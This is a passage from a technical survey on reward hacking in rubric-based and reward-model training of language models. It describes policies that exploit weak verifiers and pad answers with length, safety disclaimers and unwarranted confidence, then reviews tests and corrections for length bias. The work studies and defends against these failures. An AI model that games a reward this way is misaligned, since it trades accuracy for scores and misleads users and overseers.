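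The full rubric has 16 criteria for this simple question. Some require a separate section headed "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two names for the condition, each used at least twice. Only two criteria concern brevity and focus, and a policy could probably satisfy one of them by opening with a short, direct sentence, however long the rest of the response is.

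### The Scale AI study

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the effects of training a policy against such rubrics. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large, automatically generated collection. During training, a language model called the verifier checked which criteria each answer met. The researchers trained on each subject once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers for evaluation only.

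This design separates two faults. The verifier may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may omit something that matters.

To measure the first fault, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had started to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake. They credited a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact point. Such mistakes make a "mentions X" criterion even easier to satisfy.

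The second fault appeared even with the stronger verifier. The panel compared the trained medical policy with the starting model on 500 questions. With the rubric in front of them, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The judges who worked without the rubric also rated particular qualities from 1 to 7:

| | Starting model | After training | Change |
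|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges agreed on the direction of the changes in completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

The judges' instructions probably account for part of the result. Judges had to pay special attention to factual errors and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. On the scale for factual correctness, three or four wrong claims earned a 3 and five or more earned a 1. Doubling an answer's length with the same proportion of errors would therefore lose marks. Medical and science experts had checked how well the panel applied individual criteria, but not its overall ratings.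 Still, a fall of almost three points in conciseness is hard to attribute to the wording of the instructions alone.

The researchers sorted the 12,956 rubric criteria for these questions by what they rewarded. About 90% of the weight went to including things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. After training, answers met 42.5% of the criteria for things to include, up from 27.6%, but only 49.6% of the criteria for things to avoid, down from 51.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers such as advice to consult a doctor, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer.

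Over the same run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given question, answers that met more "contains" criteria tended to be longer, with a correlation of 0.53, while the correlation for "avoids" criteria was about zero. Longer answers contained more claims and more incorrect ones. But the proportion of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with the number of "contains" criteria met, which suggests that the additional errors came mainly from additional claims.

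Mahmoud and colleagues stress that the link between these criteria and length is correlational. They compared each question with itself across eight checkpoints, which controls for differences in difficulty between questions but not for general changes over training. Any two quantities that both rise during a run will correlate on this measure. They also trained each configuration only once and didn't try a rubric with a different mix of criteria.

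The researchers repeated the analysis on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points, and answers grew by a factor of 1.7 instead of nearly three. The paper links these weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid. The rubrics' balance can't explain the smaller drop in quality, because the policy never trained on them and the judges who rated quality never saw them. A more likely reason is that the questions were different.

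*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to testing causes, because it varies one part of the training at a time and measures how appropriate the answers are. One variant's answers were 42% shorter but no more appropriate, so length alone was not the cause. A KL penalty helped only by keeping the policy near the untrained model, as the earlier derivation predicts. Fine-tuning directly on example answers from RubricHub raised appropriateness from the untrained model's 54.1 to 66.3. The harm appeared only when the same data was turned into a reward that adds up separate criteria.

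### Remedies for rubric rewards

The obvious correction is to add criteria for what an answer must not contain. In the nursemaid's elbow example, suppose a sixth criterion of equal weight penalizes repetition and unrequested advice. The full answer stays at 1.0 and the padded one drops to 0.83, so training favors the full answer over the padded one. The short answer rises only to 0.5. If most parents want the short answer, penalizing padding won't train the model to give it, and someone has to remove the criteria that require more than the question asks for.

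Such criteria have practical limits. Under GRPO, a penalty has no effect until some answers in the group incur it, because until then it adds the same amount to every score and cancels out. Listing the facts an answer should include is also much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed targeted negative criteria but did not test them. Changing the weights of existing criteria may not be enough either. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a reweighted rubric still left appropriateness at 25.3, less than half the untrained model's score. Having a judge read all the criteria and give one overall mark worked better in medicine and dialogue. In science, where the criteria describe whole derivations, it recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for a method that first grouped and rewrote the criteria.

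A second safeguard is to have judges compare the trained policy with the starting model without seeing the rubric. The Scale AI researchers found the loss of quality this way, and a developer could run the same comparison at intervals during training and stop when the judges begin to prefer the starting model. This detects the fault but doesn't correct the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the developer measures how much less probable those answers become once the rubric is hidden. This gap correlated with the panel's rubric score at 0.91 to 0.97. A developer can therefore use it to detect that the policy is exploiting a weak verifier, but not that the rubric omits something.

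Rubric Dropout, published in August 2026, changes the reward. At each training step, Yang and colleagues remove a new random share of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and score every answer in the group on those that remain. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, an answer that leads its group because of a single criterion loses that lead in half of the steps, while one that leads on five separate criteria loses its whole lead in about 3%. Both leads shrink by the same factor on average, so dropout mainly makes the single-criterion lead a less reliable target. The researchers offer this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

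They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on RubricHub questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to questions from other sources, with different rubrics. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% and averaged 28.2% late in training, although the verifier's score kept rising. With half the criteria dropped, the late average was 30.1%. On science questions, dropout raised the late average from 50.4% to 57.4%. The peaks were similar with and without dropout, so dropout mainly reduced the later decline. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

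If two criteria cover the same thing, dropping each independently with a 50% chance removes both only a quarter of the time, whereas dropping them as a block removes both half the time. For the largest model, dropping near-duplicates together raised scores late in training by another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

The science result is more convincing than the medical one. Most settings had a single run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria dropped. Its late scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the run without dropout. Chance differences between runs can therefore be as large as the medical gains.

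Dropout also seems better suited to preventing templated answers than to limiting length. Yang and colleagues found that, late in training without dropout, answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. Dropout kept the answers more varied. But an answer that mentions everything scores full marks on any selection of "mentions X" criteria. In the five-item example, the full and padded answers still score 1.0 whichever criteria remain, and the short answer still averages 0.4.

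## Testing a reward model before training

A reward model trained on carefully defined labels can still score the wrong thing, and finding this out before training a policy saves work. The simplest tests need only a set of answers and their scores, while the most laborious need matched right and wrong answers that someone has checked.

### Correlation between score and length

The first test is whether longer answers score higher, and there are two ways to calculate it. A pooled correlation treats the answers to all questions as one set. A within-prompt correlation compares only answers to the same question, and the developer then averages the results over many questions. The two can disagree completely. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to three answers to each of two questions:

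| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1: words | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Question 1: score | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Question 2: words | 120 | 150 | 180 |
| Question 2: score | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Within each question, the score rises by one point for every 30 extra words, so the within-prompt correlation between length and score is 1. The pooled correlation over all six answers is zero because the second question has longer answers but lower scores. A developer who checked only the pooled figure would see no length bias, but best-of-n selection would choose the longest answer to both questions, and GRPO would give each of those answers an advantage of +1.2.

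The pooled figure also depends on differences that have no effect on training. For example, adding three points to every score for question 2 would raise the pooled figure from 0 to 0.99.

Fein and colleagues found a similar disagreement in real reward models. They sampled 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval questions, scored them with five reward models and applied an existing correction for length. Ignoring signs, the average pooled correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average within-prompt correlation, which affects which answer wins, rose slightly from 0.10 to 0.12. For three of the models, the within-prompt correlation changed from positive to negative.

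Even the within-prompt average can hide a reward model's length preferences. If the model favours long answers to half of the questions and short answers to the other half, the average can be zero, so the spread across questions matters too.

### Controlled rewrites

A correlation can't show whether the longer answers deserved their higher scores. To find out, a developer can take one answer, change a single property and compare the scores. The first 36 words of answer C, the clear explanation of why 1900 was not a leap year, make a convenient original:

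| Version | Text | Words | The score should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No. A year is a leap year if it divides evenly by 4, except that a century year must also divide by 400. 1900 divides by 4 but not by 400, so it had 365 days. | 36 | – |
| Longer, same content | No, it was not. A year counts as a leap year if the number 4 divides into it evenly, with the one exception that the number 400 must also divide evenly into any year that is a century year. The number 4 does divide into 1900, but the number 400 does not, and for this reason the year had 365 days. | 61 | not rise |
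| Same length, off topic | Julius Caesar introduced a leap day every fourth year in 45 BC. Pope Gregory XIII changed the rule in 1582, and countries adopted the new calendar at different times. Britain waited until 1752, Russia until 1918. | 36 | fall sharply |
| Same sentences, worse order | 1900 divides by 4 but not by 400, so it had 365 days. No. A year is a leap year if it divides evenly by 4, except that a century year must also divide by 400. | 36 | fall a little |

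Testing hundreds of answers this way requires a language model to rewrite them, and the model may change more than the developer asked. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this problem in *RATE* with film reviews. They added typing errors to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make each review begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the errors. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if the reward model penalized opening vowels. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6.

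One remedy is to rewrite an answer twice and compare the two rewrites. Both have passed through the rewriter, so any tidying it does cancels out. To test length, for example, the developer has a model lengthen an answer, then shorten the result, and compares the longer version with the shorter one. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

This works if the rewriter makes the same unintended changes in both directions, and if their effect on the score doesn't depend on the property being tested. The first condition is doubtful for length, because a model that lengthens an answer often adds facts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its length test with a sentence about the benefits of exercise. The longer version names jogging and cycling, recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. A reward model that preferred it might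 be rewarding detail rather than length, so a developer should check that both versions contain the same facts.

Reber and colleagues found that length had a much smaller effect on the scores of several reward models of the time than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. They argue that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. But the policies that Singhal and colleagues trained did write longer answers. The covariance rule predicts this whenever longer answers score higher, whatever the reason. The within-prompt correlation therefore helps to predict whether answers will grow longer, and the rewrites help to show whether the reward model rewards length itself.

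People share some of a reward model's preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models on rewrites that exaggerated one feature at a time, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models strongly favoured lists, but they disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs. When the rewrite replaced a few specific claims with many vague ones, they disagreed on more than half. The second result is much more worrying for a developer who wants detailed answers.

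Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, used rewrites to test length and relevance together. They lengthened good answers, shortened the lengthened versions, and wrote other long versions that drifted off topic. A standard reward model built on Gemma 2 9B preferred the shorter version only 24.6% of the time. Between the two long versions, it chose the relevant one exactly half the time, no better than guessing. These figures are rough because the test sampled only 100 preference pairs per subject and the drift was slight.

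Pairing a response with the wrong question is a better test of whether a reward model checks relevance than deleting the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models that judge mathematical solutions. When the models picked the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% with no selection. Pairing the solution with a different question, or changing the numbers in the question, moved the scores more than deleting the question did, probably because the models could infer a missing question from the solution.

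### RM-Bench

Controlled rewrites show whether style affects the score, but not whether it can outweigh a factual error. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests this by crossing correctness with style. The benchmark has about 1,300 prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. Outside the safety prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answers, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the stronger writer. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. This gives nine comparisons per prompt:

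| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Correct answer detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Correct answer detailed and formatted** | easy | easy | normal |

In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Liu and colleagues give an example about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and a wrong answer, which differed only in saying "entanglement" instead of "superposition", 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66.

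The best reward model in 2024 averaged 70.1% overall but only 46.6% on hard comparisons, which is worse than random guessing. Scores have risen a lot since. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an overall score of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and 82.6% for a model from the same series built on Qwen3.

An overall score can still hide a style bias. Easy, normal and hard comparisons count equally, so an average of 92.8% means that hard accuracy is at least 78.4%, even if the model made no mistakes on the other two. An average of 82.6% guarantees only 47.8%. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives the full breakdown for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on an older public dataset:

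| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% |
| Code | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% |
| Overall, including safety | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

On hard mathematics comparisons, this model scored the wrong answer higher nearly four times out of five. Higher accuracy on easy comparisons than on hard ones indicates a bias toward length and formatting, while the reverse indicates a bias toward brevity. One correction in *Patterning in Practice*, based on length alone, overshot and left accuracy higher on hard comparisons than on easy ones.

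That work also used RM-Bench to design its corrections, so a better RM-Bench score afterwards is weaker evidence than a better score on unfamiliar questions. The newer *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) excludes answers shorter than 200 tokens and has the reward model pick the best of several answers, because earlier work found that benchmark accuracy was a poor guide to how useful a reward model is in practice. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models handle differing preferences, measuring pairwise accuracy, best-of-n accuracy and the consistency of rankings.

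### Accuracy with concise and verbose correct answers

In *One Bias After Another* (March 2026), Fein and colleagues applied a simpler version of the same idea to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each problem, they used a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a rewrite of the correct one (477 words). They measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one. The oldest model, DeBERTa, dates from 2023, and the others are recent models from Skywork and the Allen Institute for AI.

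| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose | Change (points) | Within-prompt correlation, GSM8K | Pooled correlation, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | +0.30 | +0.61 |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | +0.03 | +0.37 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | +0.02 | +0.27 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | −0.01 | +0.30 |
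| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | −0.02 | +0.47 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about the same length. Its 83.7% comes from choosing the longer solution, so it would appear competent on any test where correct answers tend to be longer. All four newer models, by contrast, did worse when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for length.

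A developer who penalised length because they assumed reward models favour it would make the newer models worse. The pooled correlations on RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, are positive for all five, which could have led a developer to make this mistake. The Skywork Llama model scored 92.8% on RM-Bench, so even a very high score there doesn't guarantee that a model is neutral about length.

The size of these drops is less certain than their direction. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the verbose versions under instructions to add explanation and context, and it may have introduced mistakes that a reward model should penalise. Only the verbose solutions went through a rewriter, which is the weakness Reber and colleagues identified. The experiment also included no verbose wrong solutions, so it does not show how often the newer models would reject them.

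Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers on four sets of questions, and the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 23 percentage points. Training against such a reward would encourage the policy to sound confident whether or not it is right.

### Probing for coherence and verbosity

Another test examines what a reward model represents internally. Before producing a score, the model turns the question and answer into a long list of numbers. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept the reward model fixed and trained a small classifier to predict other labels from this list. Its benchmark, MRMBench, covers six qualities, with labels for coherence and verbosity taken from HelpSteer.

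In the version with two labels per quality, one reward model from the Llama 3.1 family identified coherent answers with 69.9% accuracy and verbose ones with 82.2%. A general chat model from the same family, not trained as a reward model, scored 67.0% and 79.1%, so preference training had apparently added little information about either quality.

It is hard to conclude more from these figures. Three reward models with different base models all scored exactly 82.2% on verbosity, which suggests that their classifiers may have always chosen the most common label. Even an accurate classifier would show only that information about verbosity is present, since a reward model needs that information either to reward verbosity or to penalise it. Still, Huo and colleagues found that benchmark scores correlated strongly with the quality of policies trained with PPO, so the benchmark may help in choosing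 between reward models.

### Logical order and answers from later in training

Few of these tests measure logical order. RM-Bench varies correctness and style, and HelpSteer's coherence label covers much more than order. Xu and colleagues removed solution steps, which makes a solution incomplete as well as harder to follow.

The most direct test of coherence is to shuffle the sentences. In *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021), shuffling changed the scores of three automatic essay markers by only 2% to 10%. However, a full shuffle may be too easy for current models to detect. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021) reports that a model could tell original from shuffled text with 97.8% accuracy, probably by learning to recognise shuffling instead of coherence. Moving whole blocks of sentences made the task harder for models but not for people.

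*CRoS* (2026) applies the idea to chains of reasoning. It shuffles the steps and measures how much less probable the final answer becomes, then uses the difference as a training reward. A developer could shuffle the parts of an answer in the same way and compare the reward scores of the original and shuffled versions. Someone would first need to confirm that the new order is worse, because many lists read equally well in any order.

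A second weakness of all the tests above is that they use answers written before training. On ordinary GSM8K solutions, the four newer models in Fein and colleagues' study had within-prompt correlations close to zero, yet nearly tripling the length of the correct solution lowered one model's accuracy by 25 points. Training can likewise push a policy towards lengths and styles that the test answers didn't cover, and a formal proof shows that tests before training cannot rule out the resulting faults. Repeating the correlation and the rewrites on answers sampled during training would catch some of these faults early enough to stop the run.

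## Removing the effect of length from a reward

Some reward models pay for length as such, whatever the words say. Developers can correct the scores, retrain the reward model, or alter it at the moment of scoring. All of these methods treat a score as a sum:

score = quality + effect of length

Methods for removing the effect of length from a reward differ in how they estimate that effect, and most fail when the estimate also includes some of the effect of quality. The direction of the length bias also matters, since Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models already give lower scores to correct answers that are wordy.

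### A fixed penalty

The simplest correction charges the same amount, c, for every token or character:

corrected score = score − c × length

Take a reward model that scores three answers to one question:

| Answer | Characters | Score | With c = 0.001 | With c = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief but wrong | 300 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| Correct and explained | 1,500 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Same content, padded | 1,800 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

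Before the correction, the model ranks both correct answers above the wrong one but mistakenly scores the padded one highest. A penalty of 0.001 per character corrects that mistake but puts the wrong answer first. The penalty reverses a ranking whenever the gap in score divided by the gap in length is smaller than c, the penalty per character. For the wrong answer and the explained one, this ratio is 0.8 / 1,200, or about 0.0007. A penalty of 0.0005 gives the right order here, but it would fail on a question where the correct answer scored 0.8 points higher than the wrong one and was 3,000 characters longer.

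A developer could instead choose the c that removes all correlation between score and length, which is Cov(score, length) / Var(length). In this example c is about 0.0006, and the padded correct answer scores just below the wrong one, 0.99 against 1.01. The longer answers deserved part of their higher scores, and the penalty removed that part too. Training also shifts the covariance, so a c chosen beforehand gradually stops removing the correlation.

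The right length penalty also depends on the reward model, because reward models use different scales. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) subtracted 0.001 per character from the scores of eight reward models with a strong length bias, then used the corrected scores to rank 184 chat models. The penalty improved most of the rankings, but it made one worse and had no effect on another.

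For DPO, Park, Rafailov and colleagues put the same penalty into the loss in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). They subtract c × length from the reward in the objective with the KL penalty. Solving for the reward, as ordinary DPO does, then gives this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × (R(chosen) − R(rejected)) + c × (length of chosen − length of rejected))

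Here σ(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and R is DPO's log-ratio of an answer's new probability to its starting probability. At the start of training, R is zero for both answers, and ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 in the update. Suppose c is 0.001 per token and the answers differ by 300 tokens. The weight falls to 0.43 if the longer answer was preferred and rises to 0.57 if the shorter one was, so the policy learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred. But this loss still penalizes a fact and a filler phrase of the same length equally.

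### Post-hoc calibration

Huang and colleagues replace the fixed charge with a curve estimated from the reward model's own scores:

1. Collect a set of answers with their lengths and scores.
2. For each answer, take the others closest to it in length (by default a third of the set) and give the closest ones the most weight.
3. Fit a straight line to their scores and read off its value at the answer's own length.
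4. Reduce the weight of answers that lie far from the fitted curve, and refit. Repeat this a few times.
5. Subtract the fitted value from the answer's score.

This method subtracts from each answer's score the average score of answers of about the same length. If an answer scores 2.0 and answers of similar length average 1.8, its corrected score is 0.2. The reward model doesn't have to be retrained, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. The average can rise or fall with length, so the method also works for a reward model that penalises length.

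Across 33 reward models, calibration raised the RewardBench score by an average of 2.93 points. It reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02, while the fixed penalty reduced it to 0.21. Huang and colleagues then trained policies with DPO, pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of five sampled answers to each of about 60,000 requests. The length-controlled win rate below is AlpacaEval's estimate of how often a policy would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

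| Policy and reward model | Length-controlled win rate, original scores | Calibrated scores | Characters per answer, original scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106 | 1,780 |

The training results are better evidence than the RewardBench gains. Always choosing the shorter answer scores 60% on RewardBench and 90% on its hard chat pairs, so the benchmark favours any correction towards shorter answers. Huang and colleagues even got their highest score by subtracting 1.4 times the fitted curve, which is more than the whole bias they estimated.

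Calibration assumes that true quality, averaged over a general set of requests, doesn't depend on length. If longer answers contain more correct facts, the curve includes the credit for those facts, and the method removes that credit.

The curve also pools answers to different questions, so a straight-line fit would miss the length bias in the earlier two-question example. Fitting the difference in score against the difference in length between answers to the same question would avoid this. Huang and colleagues did this for a GPT-4 judge that only compares answers in pairs.

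### Two outputs: ODIN

A developer who can retrain the reward model can separate length from quality during training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two final layers, or heads, that read the same internal representation. One produces a quality score and the other a length score. The Bradley–Terry loss applies to their sum, so together they have to explain the judges' choices. A second loss steers length into its own head:

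length loss = |correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length)

A third term keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so that they draw on different features. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality score.

On held-out comparisons, a rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The researchers also trained many policies from Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, and plotted GPT-4's ratings against answer length. At lengths of 210 tokens and above, policies trained with ODIN had the better Pareto front, even though the competing policies were trained with a tuned length penalty and a cap on the reward. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's.

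However, the reward model kept more of its length preference than the correlation suggests. The quality score matched people's choices 82.4% of the time when they had chosen the longer answer, but only 45.4% of the time when they had chosen the shorter one. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test comparisons, so these figures imply that the quality score was still higher for the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the standard reward model. A likely reason the correlation understates this preference is that ODIN also pools answers to different questions when calculating it.

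### A fitted curve inside training: FiMi-RM

ODIN's length loss uses a linear correlation, which can miss a relation that bends. FiMi-RM, from Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, learns the shape of the relation in three stages:

1. Train a standard reward model, with its length bias intact.
2. Train a small network that sees only an answer's length and tries to predict the reward model's score.
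3. Train the reward model again, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The two models take turns, eight steps at a time, so the small network can follow the bias as it changes.

The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. A fixed per-token penalty doesn't fit this curve well. Suppose the score rises by 0.01 per token up to 100 tokens and then stays level. A penalty of 0.01 per token is right for answers up to 100 tokens, but it subtracts 3 points from a 300-token answer that gained only 1 point from its length.

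Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on a version of HH-RLHF, using reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. The last column follows from the accuracies and from the fact that people preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs:

| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | Favours the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | about 65% |
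| Fixed penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | about 63% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | about 63% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | about 57% |

FiMi-RM scored longer answers higher about as often as people preferred them, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. With DPO, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 58.6% to 62.2% and cut the average answer from 254 tokens to 174. With best-of-8 selection, it raised the win rate from 68.3% to 72.6%, compared with 71.4% for ODIN.

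The bend in the curve at 100 tokens comes from one dataset of fairly short conversations, so a developer should refit the curve for each reward model. The method is still designed to remove any relation between length and score. Zhao and colleagues themselves question this goal, since people often prefer a thorough explanation to a brief, vague one.

### Counterfactual training pairs

Instead of changing the loss, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, change the training data so that length and content vary independently. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of variant:

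- **Same content, different length.** The rewriter adds or removes filler and repetition until the answer is about as long as its rival.
- **Same length, different content.** The rewriter removes or replaces details without changing the length much.

Suppose the reward model scores a 200-word answer above an 80-word one, but reverses the ranking when the rewriter cuts the longer answer to 80 words. Kim and colleagues conclude that length decided the original ranking. They marked a pair as biased if this reversal happened in more than half of the comparisons with rewritten versions, which was true of 47% of pairs. They then added training pairs in which the original 80-word answer is preferred to the shortened one, and pairs in which an original answer is preferred to a degraded version of the same length. This produced about 412,000 training pairs.

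They retrained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on these pairs and tested it on comparisons where people had preferred a much shorter answer. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. A cheaper variant that trained only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA) stayed at 24.8%. Kim and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and compared them with Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval:

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length (characters) |
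|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 17.0% | 25.7% | 2,061 |
| PPO, standard reward model | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| PPO, ODIN | 12.2% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
| PPO, retrained reward model | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

Shorter answers alone can't explain the improvement, because the ODIN policy wrote equally short answers and did much worse. Kim and colleagues had moved ODIN to a new base model, and their result shows that a correction moved this way can lower quality as well as length.

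Retraining removed a harmful preference but did not make the reward model good at judging content. The retrained model scored 50.6% on the first version of RewardBench and 49.3% on the length test, both about what guessing would achieve.

The new labels may also be wrong. An answer can be cut from 200 words to 80 without losing information only if it was mostly padding. If the rewriter drops facts, the reward model's choice may change for a good reason, but the method still treats that choice as biased. Kim and colleagues used a small classifier to filter out rewrites that changed the meaning. A developer should also compare the facts in the two versions, as with controlled rewrites.

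### Intervening at scoring time

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) change a reward model's internal signals as it scores an answer, without changing its weights. They ran 500 RewardBench examples through the model and recorded how strongly each neuron responded. They then looked for neurons whose responses rose or fell most consistently with one of five surface features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. At scoring time they fix those neurons at their median values, so these features have less influence on the score.

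They tested this on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the hard comparisons:

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, fixed penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM, post-hoc calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM, neurons fixed | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
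| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, fixed penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX, post-hoc calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, neurons fixed | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids the losses on easy comparisons that the other corrections cause. It does so largely by changing little, as every figure moved by less than two points. Calibration brought GRM's easy and hard accuracy nearly level, as expected of a judge that ignores style. With FsfairX it overcorrected, creating a strong preference for plain answers. The corrections mostly replaced one kind of error with another, since none raised overall accuracy by more than two points.

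When the researchers used the modified reward models to choose DPO pairs for Llama-3-8B, the results were better than these figures suggest. With GRM, the length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9% and the plain win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%, while answers stayed about the same length. The fixed penalty raised the length-controlled rate further, to 44.5%, but lowered the plain rate to 40.2%.

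The method reduces length bias more for some reward models than for others. GRM scored the longer answer higher in 54.9% of the DPO pairs before the intervention and 51.7% afterwards. For FsfairX, the share stayed at about 63%. Tuning on the same 500 examples led the researchers to use about 21,500 neurons for GRM but only 1,900 for FsfairX, which may explain the difference.

### When the request calls for length

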